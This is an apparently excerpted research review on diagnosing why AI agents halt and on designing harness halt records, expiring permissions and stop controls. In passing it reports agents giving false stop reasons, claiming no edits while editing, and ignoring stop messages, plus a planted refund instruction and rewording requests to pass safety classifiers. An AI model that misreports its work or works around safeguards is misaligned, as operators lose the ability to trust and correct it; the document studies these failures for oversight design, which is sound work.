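Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed people animated clips of a simulated robot failing to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each failure had one of six causes, such as the object being too far away. Participants first diagnosed six failures without help, then 12 more. During those 12, one group still got no explanation, and each of the other four got a different kind. If the object was hidden, for example, one group was told only the failed action (the robot could not find the object), and another was also told the cause (the object was hidden from view). The other two groups got these same explanations plus the last action the robot had completed (scanning its surroundings).

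The researchers excluded ten people who had made no mistakes without help, which left 70. Explanations that included the cause improved people's diagnoses more than explanations that left it out. Those people had just heard the answer, so their choice of fix is a better test. On that test, people who heard the cause improved significantly more than people who heard no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people whose explanation left out the cause. The researchers recommend giving both the cause and the last completed action, although they don't show that the last completed action helps once people know the cause.

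Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) used a real robot instead of the clips in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Each of 55 people worked with the robot to fill a shelf, and sometimes the robot could not reach where an object belonged.

| Explanation | What the robot told the person | Objects that people placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | It could not place the object, and the person should do it. | 18% |
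| With the cause | It could not place the object because the destination was out of reach. Could the person do it? | 36% to 45% |
| Fullest | It could carry the object but not place it, because the destination was out of reach. Could the person put it on the part of the shelf that the robot could not reach? | 61% to 73% |

The researchers suspect that people who failed had often put the object on the upper shelf when it belonged on the lower one. If so, these people knew that the robot needed help but not what had stopped it. They also had little reason to think they had made a mistake, because the object was on a shelf.

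The fullest explanation differed from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't show which part helped. The wording of the request seems most likely to have helped, because it specified where the object should go. Most groups had only 11 people, so 18% is two people.

More explanation did not always help. In the first round, when an object was too heavy for the robot, 82% of people who got the brief explanation solved the problem, compared with 55% of those who also heard the cause. With 11 people per group, that gap could easily be chance, and it disappeared in later rounds. When the robot could not grip an object, the explanation hardly mattered because the fix was obvious.

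In the first round, people who heard the brief explanation placed far fewer of the out-of-reach objects correctly than people who heard the fullest one, but afterward they were not significantly less satisfied with their explanation. Asking operators whether a stop message was helpful could therefore fail to reveal that it sends them to the wrong setting.

An explanation can also include too much. Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, showed 90 people pictures of cluttered rooms in which a robot could not pick up an object. Some explanations listed everything the robot's software had recognised about the object and its neighbours, while others included only the facts that explained the failure. People diagnosed the failures better with the shorter explanations.

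In the same study, some people got explanations from an older system that could name only a few causes, all related to where objects were. When the real cause was a property of the object, such as being fragile, these explanations made people's understanding worse. Software that must pick a stop reason from a fixed list can mislead an operator in the same way. An operator told that a login has expired, for example, may never learn that the disk is full.

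Even a correct request may not help someone who lacks the background to understand it. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, built an online game in which one person wrote a request on behalf of a stuck robot and readers tried to carry it out. Only some readers could see extra information, such as the names of the robot's parts. Across 321 requests that went to both groups, readers with the extra information succeeded 76.9% of the time and those without it 60.1%.

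The gap was widest when readers had to connect two parts with invented names such as "Vornak". Uninformed readers did better if the request also described the part's shape or colour. The gap remained even though the writers knew what their readers might not be able to see. It also remained when language models replaced the writers, with success rates of 73.9% and 57.5%. Readers could not ask questions, though doing so would probably have helped.

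An agent's ticket that asks for "a writable root" is likewise precise only to someone who already knows how the Codex sandbox works. The language model that rated the ImpasseBench tickets could presumably interpret such terms, so it may have accepted tickets that would be unclear to a new operator.

### Changing a step and running the agent again

The robots' explanations were useful because someone had worked out the cause in advance. For a real agent, the simplest way to find the cause is to give a language model the record of the run and ask where the run went wrong. This worked badly at first. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best method identified the faulty step only 14.2% of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

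*CausalFlow* tests each step by experiment:

1. Take one step of the failed run and ask a language model for *K* small corrections to it (three in the main experiments).
2. Keep everything before that step, substitute a correction, and run everything after it again.
3. Check whether the new run succeeds.
4. Repeat for every step except the last.

Each step then gets a causal responsibility score (CRS):

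CRS(*i*) = max { *V*(*i*, 1), …, *V*(*i*, *K*) }

Here *V*(*i*, *k*) is 1 if the run succeeds after correction *k* to step *i*, and 0 if it still fails. A step therefore scores 1 if at least one correction to it makes the run succeed. The score resembles the but-for test, but it measures whether a better version of the step would have prevented the failure.

Suppose an agent has to price three boxes at $12 each, less 10%. It looks up the price, multiplies and gets $32, takes off the discount, and reports $28.80. Correcting the multiplication to $36 and rerunning the rest gives the right answer, $32.40, so the multiplication scores 1. But the discount step could also score 1, if a correction to it redoes the whole calculation. Even the lookup could score 1, because any change to it makes the agent multiply again, and one rerun that happens to multiply correctly is enough.

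Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%) on mathematics, programming, web research and medical questions. They report a cost of about 5 to 15 cents per repair. Dividing their total costs by the number of repairs gives 5 to 51 cents, though those totals include the original runs.

The 43% measures how often the method found a correction that worked, not how often it found the cause. The researchers report that 68% to 84% of the steps it blamed were the right ones, but they count a step as correctly blamed if some correction to it rescues the run, which is also how the method chose the step. They did not compare its answers with causes they already knew.

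Even the repair rate warrants some caution. On three of the four benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, and nobody ran it. The model that wrote the corrections could also see the right answer. When it couldn't, the share of proposed corrections that worked fell by 21 percentage points on the web research questions. The programming results also contain a bookkeeping error, listing 1,011 passes and failures for 947 tasks.

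The method would be expensive for long runs. An 80-step run has 79 steps to test, and trying three corrections at each could mean rerunning about 9,500 steps. At 15 cents a step, that would cost about $1,400.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a way to deal with lucky reruns. The method has the model choose again from exactly the same situation, rather than correcting a step, then runs the agent to the end many times and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. In one example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation.

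Repeating the lookup could make the refund less likely, but only because the agent then has to decide again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome by a statistically significant amount, and calls it the *point of commitment*. In this case it is the decision to give the refund, since the step that issued the money only carried out that decision.

Sometimes two steps cause a failure together, so blaming only one would be misleading. Shah divides the blame with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among people who work together. In one test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. The run always fails if both original steps stay, fails 30% of the time if one stays, and fails 9% of the time if neither does. Keeping the first step therefore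 raises the failure rate by 21 points if the second step varies, and by 70 points if the second also stays. The first step's share of the blame is the average of these, 45.5 points, and the second step's share is the same. Shah's program estimated the two shares at 44 and 45 points.

An operator can't tell from these shares how many settings to change, because the Shapley value splits the blame equally whether changing one setting is enough or both must change. A Codex agent with a read-only sandbox and no approval prompts can continue if the operator changes either one. An agent blocked by both a deny rule and a read-only flag can continue only if the operator changes both.

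Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known answers and doesn't report its accuracy or cost on real agents. The method also isn't suitable for tools with real effects, since each replay of a refund could send the customer more money.

### How often these methods find a known fault

*When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) tested diagnostic methods by planting faults. The agents answered questions by running several searches in a row. The researchers changed a fact in the results of one search, let the agent carry on, and then checked whether each method could identify that search. The table covers the runs that ended in a wrong answer.

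| Method | Correct when the fault was in the first search | Correct when it was in the second | Tokens per correct diagnosis, second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the record | 43% | 49% | 3,960 |
| Repair one search and keep the later ones | 88% | 59% | 5,750 |
| Repair one search and rerun everything after it | 92% | 14% | 29,442 |

Rerunning the agent worked very well for finding faults in the first search but very badly for faults in the second. The method repairs the earliest search first and stops when the agent gets the right answer. If the fault is in the second search, repairing the first makes the agent search again, and the new results may not contain the planted error. The agent then answers correctly, and the method wrongly identifies the first search as the cause. This probably explains most of the drop to 14%.

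Keeping the later searches fixed avoids that problem, but a later search can then be mistaken for the cause. If an early error sent the agent looking for the wrong thing, repairing the later search may be enough to restore the answer. With only 51 failures in the second-search group, the difference between 49% and 59% could be due to chance.

Pothuru and colleagues also gave all three methods the correct answer, which an operator often doesn't have. In a separate experiment on more obvious faults, such as missing or irrelevant search results, the language model and the repair that kept later searches fixed were each right at most 48% of the time when the fault was in the second or third search. These scores are higher than the early score on Who&When, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. They are still too low to rely on when deciding which safeguard to remove.

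These methods also look for the cause among the agent's own steps. In the sqlparse run, no correction to a step would make the folder writable, so every step should get a responsibility score of 0. That would suggest the problem is outside the agent, but it could also mean that the language model proposed poor corrections. Someone has to change the folder's permissions to test whether they are the cause.

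### Repairs that work without a diagnosis

Getting an agent running again may not mean that the operator understood the problem. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between how well language models repaired simulated gene networks and how well they understood what was wrong. Each network had 20 genes that together controlled three visible traits. In each one, either a gene was stuck at a high or low level or an outside signal was permanently on, which pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range.

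A model could raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals, and watch the traits change. It then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment, so it could not use the treatment's result to revise its diagnosis.

| Model | Traits restored | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
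| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |

Each model worked on 20 networks, so the margins of error are wide (about 24 points either way for Opus's diagnoses). Models also got half credit for naming the right gene but the wrong kind of fault. But the gap between restoring a network and diagnosing its fault also appeared in a set of 60 networks with no half credit, where Opus restored 98% and correctly diagnosed 53%. All seven models are older than the best ones available now.

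A treatment can work without fixing the fault because genes affect one another. If a stuck gene pushes a second gene too high, and the second gene controls the trait, lowering the second gene restores the trait even though the first gene is still stuck.

Opus restored all 20 networks, including those it had misdiagnosed, so success gave no information about whether a diagnosis was right. In general, a successful repair is evidence for a diagnosis only to the extent that the repair would have failed if the diagnosis were wrong.

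A broad repair can get an agent working again without showing what stopped it. Suppose a Codex agent can't edit files in a second project, and its operator suspects the approval settings. The operator chooses full access, which removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox, and the agent finishes the job. It would have finished whichever one had stopped it, so an operator who was 50% sure of the diagnosis should still be 50% sure. Adding the second project as a writable root is a better test and a safer repair. If that always works when the sandbox is the cause, and the agent would otherwise succeed by chance 30% of the time, a success should raise confidence in the sandbox explanation from 50% to 77%.

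Lack of evidence does not explain most of the models' wrong diagnoses. The available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 networks. In networks where an experiment could rule out a competing explanation, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the true fault in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, a model tested a gene in three ways, and each result was evidence against it. Fourteen experiments later, the model blamed that gene anyway, and its treatment worked.

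Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of earlier experiments and two possible faults to choose between. When the records included the results expected from each fault, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, they chose correctly 51% to 74% of the time.

This suggests that operators could benefit from writing down what each suspected cause predicts before they change anything. Doing so takes little effort, though nobody has tested it on operators. For example, if the budget is keeping the sqlparse agent from saving its fix, the next save after a budget increase should work, but if the folder is the problem, the operating system will block the save again.

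Models that both raised and lowered the gene that was the true cause diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for models that changed it in only one direction. The two-way test may not explain the whole difference, because a model that had already identified the right gene as a likely cause had more reason to test it thoroughly. For a halted agent, the equivalent test is to lift a limit and then restore it.

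### Agents that give the wrong reason

Operators can also ask the agent why it stopped, or read the reason in its last message. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) collected such reasons by asking coding agents, ten times for each of 60 programs and with five models, to improve code that was already in good shape. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. In those 454 turns, they declined outright 83% of the time, asked for a concrete goal 61% of the time, and said the code was already good enough 47% of the time. Many replies did more than one of these.

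The decision to stop often didn't last. On the smaller programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped after about three turns on average, earlier than any other model. It then kept receiving vague requests that added no new requirements, and after that first stop it changed an average of 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained. Its judgement that the code was good enough may well have been correct, but it started editing again when it got another vague request.

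Jiang and colleagues also looked for turns in which an agent claimed it had nothing to change and then changed something. A keyword search flagged about 600 turns, and about 170 of them included an edit. On the larger programs, 72% of the flagged turns from Opus 4.8 included an edit. These figures are upper limits, because the search would probably also flag an accurate reply such as "I renamed one variable, and the rest is already clean."

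A false stop reason could also hide a refusal. Suppose an agent has doubts about a task, stops, and reports a missing package that is actually installed. An operator who believes the report will try to repair something that isn't broken. The repair won't remove the agent's doubts, so the agent may produce another obstacle.

An agent can also be mistaken about a limit. Suppose it stops because it believes its context window is nearly full, when the conversation takes up only 60,000 of 200,000 tokens. A larger window would not help, because the agent stopped due to its mistaken belief. The operator can check such a claim quickly, since the harness can count the tokens. The operator can also quickly check claims about time, which was the most common reason that agents in RoboARC gave for giving up.

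### Which account of a halt to trust

No experiment has compared the different sources of a stop reason on the same set of halts, so the following order is a judgement based on the information available to each source.

1. **The component that refused the action.** If the operating system refuses to save a file, its error message is direct evidence that a permission blocked that save.
2. **The harness's label for the end of the run.** This is usually accurate about the ending, but the agent may have made no progress since a much earlier refusal.
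3. **The agent's explanation, if it points to a particular failed action.** The operator can look the action up.
4. **An explanation with no such evidence, from the agent or from another model that has read the log.** Either can suggest where to look, but neither is a good enough reason to remove a safeguard.

A two-way test is better evidence than any of these four sources when it is safe and practical to run. Even the best of them, an error message, can show what blocked one action without showing what would block the next attempt.

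The agent's explanation needs checking because the model that writes it usually doesn't enforce the limit. The model receives an error message or a missing result and infers the rest, and it may also leave out a decision of its own. The harness log records the calls and their results separately. In the sqlparse case, an agent might report that the task was too large for its budget. The operator would find in the log that a save was refused long before the budget ran out, and would know to check the folder first.

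If the log contains no failed action that matches the agent's explanation, the operator has reason to doubt the explanation but not yet to reject it. A rule that denies a whole tool leaves no refusal in the log, so an agent could truthfully report that it can't run commands. The operator can check the permission rules to see whether such a rule exists. If the rules allow the tool and the log shows no error, the explanation is probably wrong, but the log may still not show why the agent stopped.

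## Design requirements for agents and harnesses

An operator who checks an agent's explanation against error messages and permission rules is reconstructing information that was already available when the software refused the action. A *halt record*, a structured entry written by the component that enforced the limit, would save most of that work by showing what stopped the agent and what would let it resume.

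The table lists nine requirements for such records and the controls around them. "Tested" means an experiment compared results with and without the mechanism. "In use" means a working system has it, and "inferred" means the requirement follows from evidence about related problems.

| Requirement | Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The account of a halt comes from its source | The enforcing component writes the halt record | In use, without a comparison |
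| The agent can hand over a problem | An escalation tool and a partly completed ticket | Tested |
| A later limit doesn't hide an earlier one | The harness keeps the earliest unresolved refusal | In use in industrial plants, inferred for agents |
| The operator can see what would let the agent resume | The record has fields for the limit, its value, its owner, the resume condition and the next constraints | Resume condition tested as part of a ticket, the rest inferred |
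| Every intervention has a target | Each change carries the number of a halt | Inferred |
| The operator learns of a miss before making it | The harness previews the effect of a change | Inferred |
| Useless changes don't stay in place | The harness retries the blocked action and restores limits | Inferred |
| Permissions end when the need for them ends | Permissions are narrow and expire | In use in industrial plants, inferred for agents |
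| A person can stop the agent without knowing what is wrong | A stop control works outside the model | In use, rarely tested |

### Who writes the record

A chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto already works partly this way. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses which of 28 chemical samples to measure, then interprets the results. The agent can't operate the measuring instrument itself. It submits requests, and several pieces of software check each one before it reaches the instrument.

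In one campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. Nine refusals came from the software that runs the agent and three from the computer attached to the instrument. Each came with an error that gave the reason. When another session was using the instrument, the agent resubmitted its samples one at a time, and when the queue was full, it waited. When a researcher had not yet allowed it to act, it posted its request in the shared project room for a person to review.

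The agent adjusted every time, but the study doesn't show that the explanations were the reason. It didn't test vaguer error messages for comparison, and the agent was also instructed to treat a refusal as information.

A laboratory can write its own checks, but an operating system does not detect that an agent is involved. For the sqlparse folder, the harness would have to copy the command, the path and the system's error message into the record without interpreting them. This kind of integration is most of the work, since the output of every component that can stop an agent has to be recorded in the same format.

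Sometimes an agent halts without any component stopping it. If the model ended its turn, the record should show that it did and that the run had reached no limit. If a deny rule removed a whole tool before the run began, the agent never received a refusal, so each record should also list the tools the harness withheld.

Detailed refusals can make misuse easier. A user who learns which phrase triggered a safety classifier can reword the request until it passes, and an agent could do the same. For safety refusals, the record could name the component and the person who can review the decision but leave out the trigger. The agent could also get a shorter version than the operator. But an agent that knows less is less able to correct the problem by itself, the way the laboratory's agent did. A record of a turn cap or a full context window contains little that needs to be withheld.

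### What the agent adds

A harness can record a refused command but often can't determine how much of the task remains. The agent has to report that, and Chen and colleagues found that agents often do so badly. In their benchmark, 97.3% of the tickets that fell short did so because the agent's account of its own progress was incomplete. They recommend explicitly asking the agent to include saved changes, unfinished work and what it has verified. The harness could fill in the saved changes from version control and add the result of the last test run, which leaves less for the agent to get wrong.

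The escalation tool is the best-tested mechanism in the table, and it greatly reduced the number of blocked runs that used up their budget. It also made some agents ask for help too early. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% without the tool to 63.7% with it, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

A harness could catch many premature requests by returning a ticket about a failed service until the agent has called the service three times. In the benchmark's temporary outage, the third call would have worked. In a real outage, the agent would make one or two extra calls. Nobody seems to have tested this rule, and it would be a bad one for actions that are unsafe to repeat, such as payments.

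### Keeping the first constraint

When an engine that drives a generator shuts down, oil pressure and the generator's output voltage both disappear. An alarm panel may then show two faults, and the operator can't tell which one caused the shutdown. An instrumentation textbook hosted by Technocrazed uses this example to explain *first-out* alarms, which mark the sensor that tripped first. ISA's 1979 standard for alarm panels, *Annunciator Sequences and Specifications*, already had a section on first-out designations.

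The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which it uses to review control rooms, also recommend first-out alarms for automatic shutdowns, to help find the initiating event. *Alarm Management Meets SIS* (2020), a paper from the control system vendor Emerson, recommends that the first-out alarm also silence the alarms that follow. It advises against an alarm for a valve that closes during a shutdown, because the operator may waste time trying to reopen the valve. An accurate alarm would then have prompted a mistargeted intervention.

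A harness can't copy this rule exactly. A plant shuts down once, but an agent can get past a dozen refusals, as the laboratory's agent did, so the earliest refusal of the run may have nothing to do with the halt. It makes more sense for the harness to keep the earliest *unresolved* refusal, and to count a refusal as resolved when the same action later succeeds. In the sqlparse run, the refused save would stay at the top of the record even after the budget ran out at step 80.

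This rule will sometimes pick the wrong refusal. An agent that can't download a package may find a copy on the disk and carry on. The failed download then remains unresolved, although it no longer matters. The harness should therefore label the entry "earliest unresolved refusal", not "cause".

The record also has to keep the later limits. By step 80 the sqlparse agent has no budget left, so the operator needs to both fix the folder's permissions and raise the cap. NRC distinguishes between suppressing an alarm, which leaves it available on request, and filtering it, which removes it, and recommends suppression for redundant alarms. A harness can do the same by displaying one entry and letting the operator open the rest.

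NRC also warns that first-out alarms are less useful when some sensors respond more slowly than others, since the first alarm may not come from the first event. This is a small problem for a harness that runs one tool call at a time, but a harness that coordinates several agents on different machines could get the order of events wrong. It would need synchronised clocks, which NRC recommends for plants.

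All this could overwhelm the operator with messages. According to *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from the power-industry research institute EPRI, hundreds of alarms often occur in the first minutes after a nuclear plant shuts down. Emerson recommends allowing an alarm only if it signals something abnormal, requires action, has a consequence if ignored and doesn't duplicate another alarm. By that standard, most of the laboratory's 12 refusals should only be logged, because the agent could deal with them. The disabled execution setting would warrant an alarm, because only a person could change it.

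### A sample record

The agent in the earlier arithmetic example had a 200,000-token context window, a 60-turn cap and a $10 budget, and it filled the window after 51 turns. The first column of values shows a record of that halt, and the second shows a record of the next halt, after the operator has doubled the window.

| Field | Halt 1 | Halt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When | After turn 51 | After turn 60 |
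| Reported by | The harness's context check | The harness's turn counter |
| Limit | Context window of 200,000 tokens | Turn cap of 60 |
| Current value | 198,500 tokens | 60 turns |
| Who may change it | Operator | Operator |
| Resume condition | Room for the next turn (3,500 tokens) | A cap above 60 |
| Next constraints | Turn cap in 9 turns, budget in 15 | Budget in 6 turns, context window in 48 |
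| Earlier unresolved refusals | None | None |
| Work so far | Two files edited, tests not run | Tests run, one failing |

Suppose the operator sees a long, expensive run and tries to double the budget. Before applying the change, the harness warns that this would not clear halt 1, because the next turn needs 3,500 tokens and only 1,500 are free in the context window. The operator then tries switching to a model with a 400,000-token window at the same price. The preview shows that this would clear halt 1, but that the turn cap would stop the run nine turns later.

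The agent resumes and reaches the turn cap as predicted. The harness marks halt 1 as cleared and opens halt 2, so the operator has no reason to undo the larger window. NRC has a comparable rule that an alarm should appear as new if its cause returns after clearing. At halt 2, the operator can see that raising the turn cap alone would allow only six more turns. The right repair now includes doubling the budget, which would have been useless at halt 1.

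The fields that forecast the next constraints are the least reliable. Later turns can cost more than earlier ones, so the harness should project the cost of the coming turns rather than use an average of past ones. It can't forecast a permission that the agent has not yet needed, so an empty field doesn't rule out further limits.

The owner field matters most when the operator isn't the owner. The NRC asks for displays that separate alarms control-room staff can clear from those that need significant maintenance. Similarly, a record of the sqlparse halt should name the system administrator, so that the operator is less likely to try settings that can't help.

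Agents seem able to write resume conditions. In ImpasseBench, the language model that rated the tickets judged 99.6% of these conditions fully specified. For the sqlparse directory, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that work could resume once the agent's user account could write to the directory and its files. A program can check that condition without the model.

### Aiming and previewing a change

Each intervention should include the number of the halt it is meant to clear. Without it, an operator supervising ten agents could apply a repair to the wrong one, or answer a halt that has already cleared by itself. The number also lets the harness detect when a second operator is working on the same problem.

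The harness can't detect some repairs, such as when an administrator changes a folder's ownership from a terminal. The operator could then tell the harness to resume halt 1, which would make it check the resume condition. That is one more step than typing "continue", and people will skip it if it is awkward.

At the Toronto laboratory, a researcher approved a campaign of up to 20 measurements, then about 20 minutes later raised the limit to 30 to have every sample measured. The change was legitimate, but the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database and bypassed the approval step. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design.

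How the harness previews a change depends on the limit. For a counter such as a turn cap, it needs only arithmetic. For a permission rule, it can check the refused call against the changed rules without running the command. For an outage, it can't make a useful prediction, so the preview needs to allow "can't tell" as well as yes and no. Similarly, the laboratory's software validates the proposed method against the instrument's requirements before a person sees the approval panel, so a method that fails never reaches the queue.

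Woods and Sarter argue that cockpit displays should show what will happen next and when, not just the current settings. They make this argument on design grounds and do not test previews. The closest experimental support is that the language models diagnosing gene networks chose between two faults much more accurately when they could see the predicted effects of each fault. It is unclear whether operators would benefit in the same way.

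A preview can also create false confidence. If a deny rule and a read-only flag both block an edit, a preview that covers only the harness's rules will show that removing the deny rule allows the edit, but the operating system will still refuse it. The preview should report only what the harness checked, for example "the permission rules would allow this edit; file permissions not checked".

Previews are risky for safety stops because an operator or agent could use them to test changes until they found one that would get past the safeguard. For these stops, the harness should offer no preview and should show who can review the decision.

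### Checking the repair and undoing useless changes

After a change, the harness should retry the blocked action before the agent does anything else, if the action is safe to repeat. This is a better test of whether the change removed the blocker than task completion is. In the ImpasseBench monitor experiment, the agent failed about half the time even after a script had removed the blocker.

If the same component refuses again for the same reason, the change had no effect on the halt, and the harness should offer to reverse it. If a different component refuses, the change should stay for now, because two constraints may be blocking the same action, as with the configuration file.

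The harness should tell the operator when it restores a limit. Automation that changes its own settings is a common source of surprise in cockpits, and an operator who believes a folder is still writable could lose an afternoon before discovering that the limit is back.

Restoring an unused increase can matter even when the original limit turns out to have been enough. In the laboratory, the campaign used exactly 20 measurements, which the original limit allowed. But the researcher could not have known that in advance, and a later attempt to repeat a failed sample would have been the 21st measurement if the instrument had been free.

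A spare allowance may also change how an agent works. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements to agents with different budgets. Agents typically found the best sample at about the seventh measurement. In a single run with a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, the agent went through the samples in order and reached the best one at the 21st. One run is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, a higher limit can make an agent slower even when it has no effect on the halt.

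### Permissions that expire

Industrial plants face the same problem when they switch off part of a safety system to test or repair it. Emerson recommends procedures for approving such a bypass, monitoring it, telling others about it and releasing it once it is no longer needed. If a bypass is still active at a change of shift, another alarm can alert the new operator. Emerson doesn't recommend an alarm when the operator at the console starts the bypass, because that operator already knows about it.

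For the sqlparse agent, an equivalent permission would cover writing to that one folder and end with the task. A reminder should appear if another operator takes over while the permission is active. Such a permission is narrower than switching off all prompts, and nobody has to remember to undo it. The laboratory's campaign approval is similarly narrow, covering named samples, one method, one injection volume and a maximum number of measurements.

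A permission that expires halfway through a task halts the agent again, and people who see many permission prompts start to approve them without reading them. Tying expiry to the end of the task should cause fewer halts than a fixed time limit, but a task that never ends would keep its permission. Adding a long time limit, such as a day, would prevent that. Emerson's advice reflects engineering practice and includes no data on how often expiry prevents harm.

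### Stopping without a diagnosis

A person who sees an agent deleting files needs to stop it before working out why. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article about who can halt AI systems and on what grounds. If Hugging Face had needed to identify the source first, the intrusion could have continued for days.

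The Toronto laboratory separates four human controls, which interrupt different things.

| Control | What it does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign approval | Holds back a campaign until a person accepts its samples, method, volume and budget | Analysis and drafting of plans |
| Execution switch | Withdraws the agent's permission to act, before its next action that changes anything | Analysis and preparation of forms for a person to submit |
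| Stop | Cancels the agent's current turn | The campaign, unless someone abandons it, and any measurement already running |
| Emergency stop | Refuses new submissions and keeps the campaign from waking the agent until a person releases it | Any measurement already running |

Separate controls let a researcher interrupt a bad line of reasoning without abandoning the campaign. Woods and Sarter criticise automation that offers only full machine control or full manual control, because the person then has to take over a worsening situation without the machine's help. But choosing between four controls takes some understanding of the system, so one of them, the emergency stop, has to be the obvious choice in an emergency.

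Nobody used the Stop control or the emergency stop during the campaign, so there is no evidence of how well they work. Laboratories and companies could test such controls in drills and measure the time between the command and the agent's last action. A stop command has to bypass the conversation with the model, since stop messages sent through the conversation failed to halt the agent that was deleting emails.

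A stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man became caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which someone stops an escalator for no reason and the sudden halt injures the people on it. Stopping an agent halfway through a database update can also do damage. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state". An agent's stop control should prevent new actions, let short actions already under way finish if interrupting them would do more harm, and list whatever is still running.

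### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

Perez argues that stopping an agent depends on authority as well as engineering. It requires the right to order the stop, evidence that justifies it and technical access to the place where the agent runs, and different people can hold each of these. A company may own an agent that uses another firm's model, runs on a third firm's servers and acts on a customer's account, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

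*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly links an organisation's control to where its agents operate. An organisation can control every agent in its own system, but it loses some of that control on a platform it shares with other firms and most of it on the open internet. A halt record could reflect this by naming who owns each limit and, separately, who can stop each part of the system.

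The law gives little guidance on stopping AI systems. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. In the incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, it was mostly the technical capacity that was missing. Two language models coded the incidents. The 80% doesn't measure how often stops fail, because cases in which a stop prevented the harm altogether are less likely to appear in such a collection.

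A stop can also be too broad if the system lacks a narrower control. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the method.

It makes sense to let more people stop an agent than restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually just delays the work, but restarting one too soon can repeat the harm. A record that makes it easy to resume could weaken this safeguard by leading people to treat a safety stop as one more item to clear, much as Therac-25 operators treated that machine's pauses.

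The harness should treat safety stops differently from exhausted limits. One click can be enough to raise a turn cap, but lifting a safety refusal should require a named reviewer to see the action the agent attempted and give a reason for allowing it. If the safety classifier was overloaded and made no judgement, the harness should record that and allow a retry. This arrangement depends on the classifier being usually right, because reviews take time and operators will look for a way to switch the safeguard off if most safety stops turn out to be mistaken.

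### Measuring whether interventions hit the cause

Numbered halts and interventions would make three measures easy to collect:

- **Hit rate:** the share of interventions that changed the binding constraint, or part of it if several constraints bound jointly.
- **Attempts:** the number of interventions before the agent resumed.
- **Needless loosening:** the number of limits that the operator loosened and left loose although the agent did not need it.

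Any one of them can mislead. In the earlier example, one of seven limits has stopped an agent, and each is equally likely to be the cause. The table shows the average result of three strategies in that case.

| Strategy | Hit rate | Attempts | Needless loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen one limit after another and restore nothing | 25% | 4 | 3 |
| Loosen all seven at once | 100% | 1 | 6 |
| Change only the limit in an accurate halt record | 100% | 1 | 0 |

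An operator judged only on hit rate and number of attempts would score best by removing every safeguard at the first halt. Safety stops that the operator deliberately left in place therefore need a separate count.

The first measure is circular if the harness uses its own record to decide what the binding constraint was, because an error in the record makes a wrong repair count as a hit. Planting faults avoids this because the researcher knows the true cause. The researcher could give half the operators an ordinary stop message and the other half a halt record, then compare their first repairs. With about 80 operators in each group, each handling one halt, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the hit rate from 60% to 80%.
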